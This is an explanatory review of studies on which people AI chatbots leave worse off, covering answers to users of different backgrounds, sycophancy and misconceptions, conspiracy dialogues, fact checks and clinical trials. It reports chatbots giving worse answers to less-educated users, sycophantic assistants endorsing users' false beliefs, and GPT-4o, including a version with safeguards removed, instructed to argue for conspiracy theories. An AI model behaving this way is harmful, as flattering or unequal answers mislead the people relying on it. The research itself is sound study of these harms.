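No real person received these answers, so the audit shows how harm could happen but not how many people it affects. The researchers used AI to write most of the biographies and acknowledge that these are caricatures, which may exaggerate the results. Few people describe themselves before asking a question, but chatbots that remember earlier conversations may have similar information. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) reports that adding a stored user profile changed the performance of 11 of 15 models on a test of emotional reasoning, nearly always for the worse. Several of the better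 models also performed differently for wealthy, well-connected users than for disadvantaged ones.

People who get worse answers than other users can also still be better off with AI than without it. Suppose someone would answer half of the science questions correctly alone. If they accepted every answer from a model that was right 69% of the time, they would gain 19 percentage points. They would get fewer correct answers than users for whom the model was right 95% of the time, but they would be worse off only if the model had replaced a source that was right more than 69% of the time.

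### Do newer models treat users differently?

The closest follow-up, *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), found smaller gaps in newer models. It gave three Claude models descriptions of invented users with different reading levels. On medical research questions, the oldest model, Claude 3 Sonnet, was right 41% of the time for advanced readers and 31% for beginners. The newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 52% and 51% of the time, but on very hard science questions it scored 54% for advanced readers and 49% for beginners. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no significant gap on any of the five question sets.

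These models also date from 2024. The beginners could be children, so the results may partly reflect their age. In all these tests, the researchers told the models to answer objectively and focus on the question. The gaps might have been larger without that instruction.

A more recent audit, *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), found a difference in the opposite direction when it tested six commercial models on advice about quitting smoking. Five of them gave fewer facts to users described as experts than to users described as novices. That may be reasonable, since experts already know the basics. The number of facts also doesn't show whether the advice was good.

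The results also depend on how users reveal their background. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared users who stated their race or nationality with users who wrote in a dialect, such as African American English or Singapore English. The two small models tested refused more often when a user claimed to be Black, but almost never refused requests in dialect. The study did not test education, but its results suggest that an audit based on stated traits may not predict how models treat people who write the way they normally do. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) also found that stating a trait affected accuracy differently from hinting at it through a name or an earlier conversation.

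The evidence on command of English comes from comparing replies to requests written in better and worse English. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English of varying quality, then gave 5,000 of these translations to 34 models that anyone can download. The translations were scored from 1 to 4 on qualities such as vocabulary and spelling. Each extra point on one quality went with a reply scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale, so going from the worst score to the best would add about 0.1 to 0.4 points. For comparison, replies from a model ten times larger scored about 0.2 points higher.

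The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their replies. But when a request lacked detail or was badly organized, the reply tended to have the same problem. Part of the effect may come from vague requests rather than poor English. Zhou and colleagues tested only the first reply, so they cannot show whether users could have closed the gap by asking again.

None of these studies repeats the MIT test with matched biographies, so Claude 3 Opus's large drop for the less educated Iranian user may be specific to that model.

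### People who don't check the answers

The harm from a chatbot's wrong answer depends on whether the person notices the error. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer to each, three right and three wrong for every participant. Participants could look things up elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

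Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Some checked everything and others checked nothing. When the chatbot was wrong, people who knew more about chatbots were more accurate. Those who consulted another AI tool also tended to be more accurate, while ordinary web searches made no clear difference. A friendlier chatbot led people to agree with more of its wrong answers.

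Skill with chatbots seems to protect people, but it was not randomly assigned, and people with more of it may also have known more about the questions. Everyone had the chatbot, so the experiment can't show who would have done better without it. Yazan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with medical questions in which people with AI were less accurate on average than people without it, even though they could search the web.

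A well-known study suggested that people who know little about AI use it more, which would put them at greater risk. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalyzed that study's survey of 401 people and found this pattern mainly for tools such as image generators and health apps. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the link was weak and depended on which other traits the analysis controlled for.

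### Assistants for people who read little

Several projects offer AI advice to farmers who read little or have few other sources of help. One of them, Farmer.Chat, has answered more than 1.5 million questions in four countries, according to *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026). *KrishokBondhu* (2025) describes a system that lets Bengali-speaking farmers ask questions by phone. This evidence shows that such services are possible and that farmers want them, but not whether the advice improves harvests or incomes.

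Speech technology often works worst for the people who need it most. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) reports on five services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Voice replies were slow, and speech recognition and translation were weak for less common languages. A farmer could therefore get bad advice because the system transcribed the question incorrectly.

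*Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a WhatsApp assistant that turns soil sensor readings into advice, such as when to water cotton. Farmers had no help at first, then a screen of readings, then the assistant, for 15 days each. They largely stopped looking at the screen within two weeks but used the assistant nearly every day. Because everyone got the tools in the same order, changes in the weather or the crop could explain any difference in results between the phases.

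The charity GiveDirectly gave 832 people in rural Rwanda access to a chatbot alongside cash grants of about $1,000. GiveDirectly's *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* reports that they asked about marriages, sick children and market prices. The chatbot was often poor at Kinyarwanda, the local language. Its voice messages were slow and unreliable, and it had little information about conditions in the villages.

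A reader of the post described how this could lead to harm. When he asked a chatbot which business makes quick profits, it suggested poultry farming, which could cost a family its savings if they can't treat diseases or prevent theft. The pilot had no control group and did not measure incomes, so it can't show whether this happened to anyone. GiveDirectly plans to compare people who get cash with people who get cash and a chatbot, which could show the chatbot's average effect on people's finances.

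### How trials leave out people who read poorly

People who struggle to read are unlikely to join an online panel, and those who do may give up when they see a long written task. The table shows how researchers recruited participants for the studies of real people described above, and what taking part involved.

| Study | Trait | Recruitment | What people had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruces and colleagues | Schooling | Three online survey panels | Read a report and write an email on a personal computer |
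| Haslberger and colleagues | Schooling | The polling company YouGov | Read long texts and write answers |
| Yazan and colleagues | Trust in chatbots and knowledge of them | Prolific, a website for paid research participants | Read a chatbot's answers and use a browser extension |
| Inouzhe Valdes | Knowledge of AI | Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs | Complete an online questionnaire |

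None of these studies sorted people by how well they read. The Argentine experiment required a personal computer, which excluded more people with less education than people with more. About 35% of eligible people who began the experiment did not finish it. This share was similar with and without AI, so the comparison remains fair for those who finished, but they may have been better readers than those who left. Even in the low-education group, 68% had used AI before. The Kenyan trial recruited business owners through Facebook, so it had a similar gap in who it reached.

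These exclusions can make a tool look better than it is. Suppose a fifth of adults read poorly and lose 0.5 SD with an AI tool, while everyone else gains 0.3. The average effect on all adults is:

0.80 × 0.3 − 0.20 × 0.5 = +0.14 SD

If poor readers make up only 2% of an online trial, the trial would on average find:

0.98 × 0.3 − 0.02 × 0.5 = +0.28 SD

The estimated benefit would be twice the true one. A trial of 1,000 people would include only 20 poor readers, so researchers would probably miss the loss even if they had tested everyone's reading beforehand.

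## Are people who already hold false beliefs harmed?

Nobody has shown that holding a false belief makes AI harmful to people it would otherwise benefit. When researchers told chatbots to argue against conspiracy theories or financial misconceptions, believers' views became more accurate on average, even among the most convinced. When they told a chatbot only to discuss a financial misconception, more people became surer of it. In a trial of AI fact checks, the harm came from the AI's mistakes about particular headlines.

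### Two opposite predictions

Misinformed people would probably benefit most from an AI that argues from evidence, because they have the most to correct, but an AI that agrees with its users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy, is likely to entrench whatever they already believe. Sycophancy occurs in ordinary products. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too agreeable.

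Suppose Nora is 80% sure of a false claim and Omar is 20% sure of it. An AI that argues from evidence lowers each person's confidence in the claim by a fifth, to 64% for Nora and 16% for Omar. An agreeable AI moves each of them a fifth of the way toward certainty in the view they already lean to, so Nora rises to 84% and Omar falls to 16%.

| | Before | After evidence | After agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
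| Nora | 80% | 64% | 84% |
| Omar | 20% | 16% | 16% |
| Average | 50% | 40% | 50% |

With the agreeable AI, the average stays at 50%, but Nora becomes more wrong and Omar more right. Prior belief would then moderate the effect, changing its sign.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested the first prediction with 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their reasons for believing it, and rated how sure they were. Some then discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it with facts that addressed their reasons. Others chatted with the model about something unrelated. Discussing the theory lowered belief in it by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

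The journal *Science* attached a warning to the paper in 2026, after Costello and colleagues found that they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that the public dataset contained errors. They have since released corrected data, in which belief still drops by about 20% among 2,044 believers. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

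Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the test with a newer model, GPT-5.2. Belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 points out of 100 after a dialogue about the theory, but by only 1.4 points after a chat about a topic such as cats and dogs, so regression to the mean explains little of the drop. The researchers then checked whether the effect, about 13 points, varied with participants' traits.

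| Trait | Change in the effect per SD of the trait | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How sure they were of the theory | −0.9 points | −3.8 to 2.0 |
| How important it was to them | −2.4 points | −5.4 to 0.6 |
| Education | −2.6 points | −5.3 to 0.1 |
| Religiosity | −0.9 points | −3.9 to 2.0 |
| Age | −0.4 points | −3.3 to 2.5 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the intervals are narrow enough to be informative. Someone completely sure of the theory was about 1.3 SD above the average believer. Even if the effect shrank by 3.8 points per SD, the dialogue would still lower their belief by about 8 points. The most convinced believers therefore gained on average, though not noticeably more than the others.

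In data that included the 2024 experiments, each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale increased the effect by about 2 points. But people with low trust still lowered their belief by an estimated 11 points, so they benefited less but were not made worse off.

Some individuals may still have become more convinced because of the dialogue. Among people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 23.1% ended below it after the dialogue, compared with 1.5% after the unrelated chat. Ignoring sampling error, this means the dialogue kept at most 1.5% of these people believing a theory they would otherwise have stopped believing. This limit does not cover people who became more certain of a theory they already believed, such as someone who went from 70 to 85. The scale also could not record any increase among people who started at 100.

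The results also support the idea that evidence causes the drop in belief. In an earlier experiment in *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 10.9 points after a normal dialogue but by only 3.8 when the model had to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments. Telling the model to inform people instead of persuading them made no detectable difference, as long as it still presented facts and counterarguments.

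Accurate AI messages helped a broader group too. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, asked 1,265 people to rate political claims around the 2024 US election and then showed them other people's answers. Some also saw a message from an AI that had been told whether the claim was true. Those who saw the AI message moved 0.35 points toward the truth on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 for people who saw only human answers. The pattern held for people skeptical of the media and across demographic groups.

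### Financial misconceptions

A chatbot may not argue against a false belief unless someone tells it to. Ross, So and Lo (2026) tested this in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* with American workers who held common misconceptions about money, such as those about predicting markets or spreading risk. Participants rated their agreement with ten misconceptions from −100 to 100 without knowing that the statements were false. The researchers picked the one each person agreed with most and randomly assigned people to four groups.

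| What participants did | People analyzed | Change in belief compared with first group | Became at least 5 points surer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined financial terms, without AI | 188 | | 10.8% |
| Wrote down their reasons, without AI | 191 | +0.8 | about 20% |
| Discussed the belief with a chatbot | 198 | +2.4 | 27.6% |
| Talked to a chatbot told to correct the belief | 144 | −49.1 | about 8% |

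After an open discussion with the chatbot, 27.6% of people became surer of their false belief. The chatbot did not necessarily harm all of them, since 10.8% of those who defined terms instead, without talking to a chatbot or defending their belief, moved just as far in the same direction. People rarely put a slider in exactly the same place twice, so some movement is expected in either group. The evidence of harm is the difference between the groups, 16.8 percentage points. Ignoring sampling error, the bounds for yes/no outcomes imply that between 17% and 28% of people became surer because they discussed the belief instead of defining terms.

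Part of that increase probably came from having to defend the belief, since the share also rose among people who only wrote down their reasons. The chatbot seems to have added another 8 or 9 percentage points.

A comparison of averages would have missed this harm. Average belief rose by only 2.4 points on a 200-point scale, which is not statistically significant. But the average would rise by about that much if 17% of people became 14 points surer and nobody else changed.

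Ross and colleagues suggest that the chatbot sometimes endorsed the misconceptions. When they repeatedly asked GPT-4o whether it agreed with each one, its answers were inconsistent, and on average it agreed with several. The chatbot could therefore have presented a mistake to a participant as reasonable.

The corrective chatbot helped people with the strongest misconceptions most. Each extra point of initial belief added about 0.6 points to the correction, so a person who started at 90 would improve by about 24 points more than one who started at 50. This is partly because strong believers had more room to improve, and the pattern did not appear in the first experiment. The open discussion's effect on average belief showed no sign of depending on how strong the misconception was.

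The evidence that the corrective chatbot did not entrench anyone's false beliefs is weaker than it looks. Ross and colleagues kept 95% to 99% of participants in the other three groups but only 76% in this one, partly because they dropped people who sent fewer than three relevant messages. If the 45 people they dropped became surer of their false belief as often as those in the open discussion, the true share who became surer would be 13% instead of 8%. If all 45 did, it would be 30%. The evidence for an average benefit is stronger, because the benefit would still be about 37 points if the chatbot had no effect on the people they dropped.

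In the first experiment, people who knew less about finance corrected their beliefs by about 23 points more than those who knew more, and they found the chatbot more credible. That trust helped them because the chatbot was right. It could also make them more vulnerable to a chatbot that is wrong, but the experiment did not test this.

### An assistant that agrees with novices

The clearest experiment on sycophancy had only 24 participants. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to fix two programs, each with four planted errors. Every student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a more corrective one for the other, in random order. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, but the researchers told the sycophantic one to support the student's ideas whether or not they were right.

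Before and after using each chatbot, students rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The researchers calculated:

confidence-weighted accuracy = average confidence, counted as positive for correct beliefs and negative for wrong ones

A student who is 60 points sure of a correct belief and 40 points sure of a wrong one would score (60 − 40) / 2 = 10.

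Students scored an estimated 21.6 points lower after using the sycophantic chatbot than after using the corrective one (interval about −35 to −8). Their number of correct beliefs hardly differed, so the gap was mostly in how sure they were. The corrective chatbot significantly improved beliefs that had been wrong, while the sycophantic one barely changed them. Neither clearly changed beliefs that had been correct.

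The results for the programs were similar. Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. Yet 17 of the 24 students did not notice that one chatbot was more agreeable.

No group worked without AI, so this does not show that the sycophantic chatbot left students worse off than they would have been without it. Students who kept their misconceptions might also have kept them if they had worked alone. The corrective chatbot also had an unusual advantage, because another model with access to the solutions identified the student's wrong beliefs for it. The gap between two ordinary chatbots would probably be smaller.

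The experiment gives little evidence on whether prior knowledge protects people. Students who did worse on a knowledge quiz beforehand did not score significantly lower afterwards (p = 0.35), but Bo and colleagues did not test whether sycophancy affected these students more than the others. They did test whether its effect varied with chatbot experience. If they coded infrequent users as 0 and frequent users as 1, the loss of 21.6 points applies to infrequent users, and frequent users lost only about 4. Since 15 of the 24 students used chatbots every day, this difference depends on very few people.

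### When the AI is wrong about some headlines

The experiments so far have been about which people are left worse off. In the trial reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024), whether people were left worse off depended mainly on which headline they were reading.

Researchers showed 1,548 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half of them true and half false. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned people to see the headlines alone, to see a ChatGPT fact check below each one, or to have the option of clicking to reveal the fact check. They had generated the fact checks in advance by asking the 2023 version of ChatGPT whether each headline was likely to be true.

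| | ChatGPT judged true | Unsure | ChatGPT judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The main outcome was discernment, which is the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false headlines they believe. It was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who always saw the fact checks than among those who saw none (interval −10.0 to 0.9). Among people who could choose whether to see them, it was 0.3 points lower (−5.5 to 5.0). The fact checks had no significant effect on discernment in sharing either. ChatGPT had identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact checks did not help people on average.

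The researchers looked separately at the headlines ChatGPT got right, got wrong and was unsure about. Among people who always saw the fact checks, belief was 12.8 points lower for the four true headlines labelled false (interval −18.7 to −6.9) and 9.1 points higher for the two false headlines ChatGPT was unsure about (1.7 to 16.4). These comparisons were exploratory, and two headlines are too few to show how people generally react when ChatGPT is unsure.

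Those six headlines account for most of the overall loss:

4/20 × 12.8 + 2/20 × 9.1 ≈ 3.5 of the 4.5 points

The other 34 headlines, including 21 that ChatGPT classified correctly, produced no gain large enough to make up for this. The sharing group showed some benefit, as people were 11.1 points more willing to share true headlines that ChatGPT had confirmed. But they were also 9.8 points more willing to share false ones for which it gave an uncertain answer.

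### Variation by item and variation by person

In a trial with many headlines, the effect can differ between people who read the same headline, or between headlines read by the same person. Subgroup analyses test for the first kind of variation. DeVerna and colleagues found the second, and they found little evidence in their randomized comparisons that attitudes toward AI or a headline's political slant mattered.

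Variation between items can still make some people worse off than others, because people ask about different things. Suppose an AI fact-checker raises everyone's accuracy by 5 points on claims it judges correctly and lowers it by 12 points on the rest. If 10% of the claims one reader checks are of the second kind, and 40% of another reader's are, the average effects are:

first reader: 0.90 × 5 − 0.10 × 12 = +3.3 points

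second reader: 0.60 × 5 − 0.40 × 12 = −1.8 points

The two readers respond to the AI in the same way, but only the second is worse off. Everyone in the trial saw the same 40 headlines, so the trial could not show who encounters the harmful ones in daily life. DeVerna and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT struggled with the true headlines because they were more recent. If so, people who check breaking news would have been most at risk from that version. DeVerna told Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT fact-checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, that this version is now outdated. Chatbots that search the web should do better on recent news, but they will also make more mistakes on some topics than on others.

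When ChatGPT mislabelled headlines, the people harmed were those who would otherwise have judged them correctly. For example, someone who already disbelieved a true headline had no correct belief to lose when ChatGPT called it false. So this trial shows harm to people with accurate beliefs at least as clearly as to people with false ones.

People who chose to see ChatGPT's fact check of a false headline were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who didn't look, even when ChatGPT correctly called it false. The fact checks may not have caused this difference, because people weren't randomly assigned to see them. They may have chosen to check headlines they already found plausible.

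The researchers later added a group of 611 people who saw human-written fact checks, which raised discernment by 18 points. These were always correct and began with a clear verdict, whereas ChatGPT gave a correct verdict on only 21 of the 40 headlines. The comparison therefore shows the value of clear, accurate fact checks more than that of human ones.

### When researchers tell the AI to mislead

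Some experiments instruct an AI to argue for something false. They show how much damage an AI can do when it is wrong, but not how often people encounter this in ordinary use.

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,724 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. GPT-4o then argued for or against the theory. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

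| Version of GPT-4o | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.8 | −11.2 |

The first two versions were about as effective at misleading people as at correcting them. Participants also rated the AI that promoted the theory as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger. A second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the damage, at least immediately afterward. People who had talked to the version without safeguards then believed the theory 5.8 points less than they had at the start.

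In all three experiments, arguing against a conspiracy theory worked less well, relative to arguing for it, on people who tended to believe conspiracy theories in general. This is the best sign that misinformed people gain less from a truthful AI, though the analysis was exploratory. It fits the finding that being surer of one particular theory made little difference, because a general distrust of official accounts is a different trait.

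Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to ignore a bad adviser. Participants answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of the questions with an assistant that was always right, right half the time or always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 21% of the time and the consistently right one 67%. Without that feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%. People who ask a chatbot about a conspiracy theory or an investment rarely get such quick feedback.

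The first of these experiments, with 123 students, also compared people who started out right with people who started out wrong. Each student's last conversation was randomly assigned to cover either a question they had answered correctly or one they had answered incorrectly, and the assistant always argued for the answer the student had not chosen. It persuaded 82% of students when its answer was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy therefore fell among students who had been right and rose among those who had been wrong, and overall it went from 51% to 47%.

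### Does the false belief itself cause the harm?

To show that a false belief turns a benefit into a harm, a trial would need to measure beliefs beforehand, include people with and without the false belief, and have a control group that doesn't discuss it with AI. None of the main experiments on ordinary chatbot behavior or truthful advice did all three.

| Experiment | Arm without AI help on the topic | Compared true and false prior beliefs | Result for false beliefs |
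|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy dialogues | Yes | No, only believers took part | Weakened on average |
| Open discussion of financial misconceptions | Yes | No, it studied only misconceptions | Little average change, but more people became surer |
| Sycophantic assistant | No | Yes | Stayed about the same |
| ChatGPT fact checks | Yes | No, people rated each headline once | Unknown |

The open discussion of financial misconceptions comes closest to showing this harm, because it made some people with false beliefs more confident in them. But the same chatbot might have weakened correct beliefs by presenting a mistaken view as reasonable. If so, the harm would come from the chatbot's unreliability, and people with accurate beliefs would need protection too.

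A trial could settle whether the harm comes from a chatbot's agreement or its unreliability. It would ask people to rate a mixture of true and false claims, then randomly assign them an agreeable chatbot, a corrective one or an unrelated task. If agreement causes the harm, the agreeable chatbot should make people like Nora more wrong and people like Omar more right. If unreliability causes it, both groups should become more wrong.

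## Which clinicians, patients and chatbot users are worse off in health trials?

AI made some radiologists less accurate at reading chest X-rays and others more accurate, but neither experience nor skill reliably predicted which ones would become less accurate. A trial of medical advice for the public and one in Kenyan clinics found no clear average benefit. Neither trial identified a group that was worse off, but both could easily have missed one. An experiment that paid people to stop using AI assistants found that ordinary use may make people slightly lonelier.

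### Estimating the effect on each radiologist

If a radiologist reads some X-rays with AI and others without it, researchers can estimate AI's average effect on that radiologist, though not its effect on any single diagnosis. A 2024 study in *Nature Medicine* did this for 140 radiologists. Most read 30 cases with AI and 30 different cases without it, and 33 read the same 60 cases both ways.

For each X-ray, the radiologists gave the probability, from 0 to 100, of 15 findings such as a rib fracture or fluid around the lungs. The AI showed them its own probabilities. The researchers took the average judgment of five chest specialists as the truth and calculated for each radiologist:

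effect = average error without AI − average error with AI

If the specialists put a finding at 90, and a radiologist puts it at 70 without AI and 80 with it, the radiologist's error falls from 20 to 10 and the effect is +10.

With so few cases per person, some radiologists would seem to lose by bad luck alone. The researchers therefore estimated how much of the variation was real and pulled each radiologist's result toward the average:

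true variance = variance of the estimated effects − average squared standard error

w = true variance / (true variance + squared standard error)

adjusted effect = w × radiologist's own estimate + (1 − w) × average of all radiologists

Suppose the average effect is 0.1 points and the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.6. If one radiologist has an estimated loss of 1.9 points with a standard error of 0.8, that estimate gets a weight of 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.64) = 0.36. The adjusted effect is 0.36 × (−1.9) + 0.64 × 0.1 = −0.62, about a third of the original loss.

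Across all findings, AI's effect on individual radiologists ranged from a loss of 1.295 points to a gain of 1.440. The half with the lower effects lost 0.36 points on average and the other half gained 0.47, so the overall average was close to zero even though AI seems to have made many radiologists less accurate.

Most of these losses were small compared with the radiologists' average errors without AI, which ranged from about 6 to 14 points. But effects were larger for some findings. For whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effects ranged from a loss of 8.9 points to a gain of 5.6.

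The reported p-value for the difference between the two halves is tiny, but it is weak evidence that the effects truly differ, because the halves of any list sorted by size will differ. The variation that remained after the adjustment is better evidence. If the differences were all noise, the estimated true variance would be near zero and the adjusted effects would be almost the same.

### Experience did not predict who would lose

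The researchers had survey data on how long 136 of the radiologists had practiced, whether they specialized in chest imaging and whether they had used AI tools before. They used two-fold cross-fitting to predict AI's effect from these traits. Radiologists with higher predicted effects gained 0.07 points (interval −0.24 to 0.38), and those with lower predicted effects gained 0.09 (−0.23 to 0.41).

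Experience may still matter somewhat. If the two estimates are independent, the interval for their difference is about plus or minus 0.45 points. The halves formed by sorting on individual effects differed by 0.83 points, so the three traits could explain up to about half of that difference.

Radiologists' accuracy without AI did not reliably predict how AI affected their performance either. At first, less accurate radiologists seemed to gain much more, but this was regression to the mean, because the researchers had used the same readings to measure both skill and AI's effect. When they measured skill on one set of cases and the effect on others, the relationship was no longer significant.

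The AI's errors predicted harm much better. The table groups the effect on radiologists' accuracy by the gap between the AI's probability and the specialists'.

| Size of AI's error | Effect on accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 points | +0.7 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| 20 to 40 | −1.5 | −2.3 to −0.8 |
| 40 to 60 | −3.6 | −4.9 to −2.2 |
| 60 to 80 | −6.6 | −8.8 to −4.4 |
| Over 80 | −16.8 | −24.3 to −9.4 |

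The radiologists often didn't notice when the AI was badly wrong. As with ChatGPT's fact checks of headlines, the losses on cases the AI got wrong cancelled most of the gains on the rest. However, X-rays that an AI misreads may be unusual in other ways, so the size of its error may not be the only reason for the losses.

### What later studies of clinicians add

Radiologists who judge their own accuracy well may gain more from AI. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) analyzes 227 radiologists from the same experiment. Among those with similar accuracy, the ones whose confidence was closer to their actual accuracy improved more with AI. Someone who is 90% sure but right only 70% of the time may reject good advice. However, the smaller improvement among the other radiologists doesn't show that AI made them worse. The experiment also didn't randomize confidence, so something else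 could explain the difference.

*Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) disputes the finding about experience. It suggests that experience may predict AI's effect when a task is difficult and normally requires highly specialized knowledge.

Reviews provide too little evidence to settle whether AI helps less experienced readers of medical scans more than experienced ones. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found several studies in which less experienced readers gained more, but many of the groups it compared contained only one reader. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, AI raised the share of small lung growths that junior readers found by 17.4 percentage points and the share that senior readers found by 11. But the figure for senior readers comes from a single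 study, and researchers defined "junior" in different ways. Even if the difference is real, senior readers were not worse off, because they also found more growths with AI.

AI errors also misled radiologists looking for breast cancer. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes a test with 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI missed a cancer. On those 14, radiologists without AI had a 32% higher detection rate than those with it.

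AI errors matter more when radiologists readily accept the AI's suggestions. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists after a hospital system introduced AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. Some rejected half of its flags, others almost none. The overall rejection rate fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year, so the radiologists most at risk from false alarms may change over time. Because the rollout was not randomized, it can't show which radiologists the AI made less accurate.

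Newer models can help doctors on average. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), 101 physicians did better with GPT-5.4 than without AI on cases that general doctors had referred to specialists for advice. Physicians who actually used AI outperformed those who didn't by a larger margin, but they chose whether to use it, so the larger gap doesn't measure AI's effect.

### People who ask a chatbot for medical advice

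A chatbot that can produce the right answer may still not help a patient. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested 1,298 people in Britain on ten medical scenarios. Participants had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they liked.

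| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with a model did no better than the control group on either measure. The researchers blame the way people and models interacted and report that neither standard medical tests nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures.

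Bean and colleagues conclude in their public summary that people are better off searching online or using their own judgment, but their abstract reports only that people with a model did no better. The abstract gives no results by age, education or medical knowledge, so it doesn't show who was most at risk.

Equal averages could also hide many losses. Suppose both groups identified a relevant condition in 34.5% of cases. Ignoring sampling error, chatbots could have made people miss a condition they would otherwise have identified in anywhere from 0% to 34.5% of cases, and helped them identify one they would otherwise have missed equally often. People who are good at finding medical information might do worse with a chatbot while others do better, but a trial could only show this if it measured that skill beforehand.

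The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants judged written scenarios. People with real symptoms know more about their own condition, but may be too frightened or ill to describe it well.

### Patients at Penda Health in Kenya

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested an assistant based on GPT-4o with real patients at 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine, treated the patients. The researchers randomly gave 52 officers the assistant, while 51 worked without it. The assistant read the officers' notes during each visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal with its advice.

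The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Treatment failure occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

Adjusting for differences between officers and between clinics reversed the direction of the result. The odds of failure with AI were 0.77 times the odds without it (interval 0.55 to 1.08). An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen.

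| | Patients with AI | Failures | Patients without AI | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 1,000 | 30 (3%) | 400 | 16 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 400 | 3 (0.75%) | 1,000 | 10 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 1,400 | 33 (2.4%) | 1,400 | 26 (1.9%) |

AI lowers the failure rate in both clinics, but the overall rate is higher with AI because a larger share of the AI group attends the clinic with sicker patients. The real trial was similarly unbalanced, as one clinic had 1,088 patients with AI and 401 without it, while another had 90 with AI and 585 without it.

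The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients (range: 13 fewer to one more). If the adjustment is right, AI is unlikely to have caused many extra failures on average. Without the adjustment, a simple calculation gives about two more failures per 1,000 (interval: four fewer to seven more). That interval would be wider if it allowed for similarities between patients seen by the same officer.

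Missing patients add to the uncertainty. The researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other. These numbers are small relative to all patients but large relative to the roughly 100 failures in each group.

### What so few failures can rule out

Agweyu and colleagues found no evidence that the effect differed by patients' age, condition or time of visit, but some of these groups were too small to be informative. The last column shows how many failures each group would have had at the overall rate of 2.1%.

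| Patients | Number in trial | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 5,794 | 122 |
| Children | 3,553 | 75 |
| With high blood pressure, diabetes or malnutrition | 1,098 | 23 |
| Seen at weekends | 561 | 12 |
| Seen at night | 356 | 7 |

If AI doubled the failure rate at night from 2% to 4%, a trial with 178 night patients in each group would have only about a 20% chance of detecting it. The planned subgroups were also based only on characteristics of patients and visits, so they could not show whether AI harmed the patients of less skilled officers.

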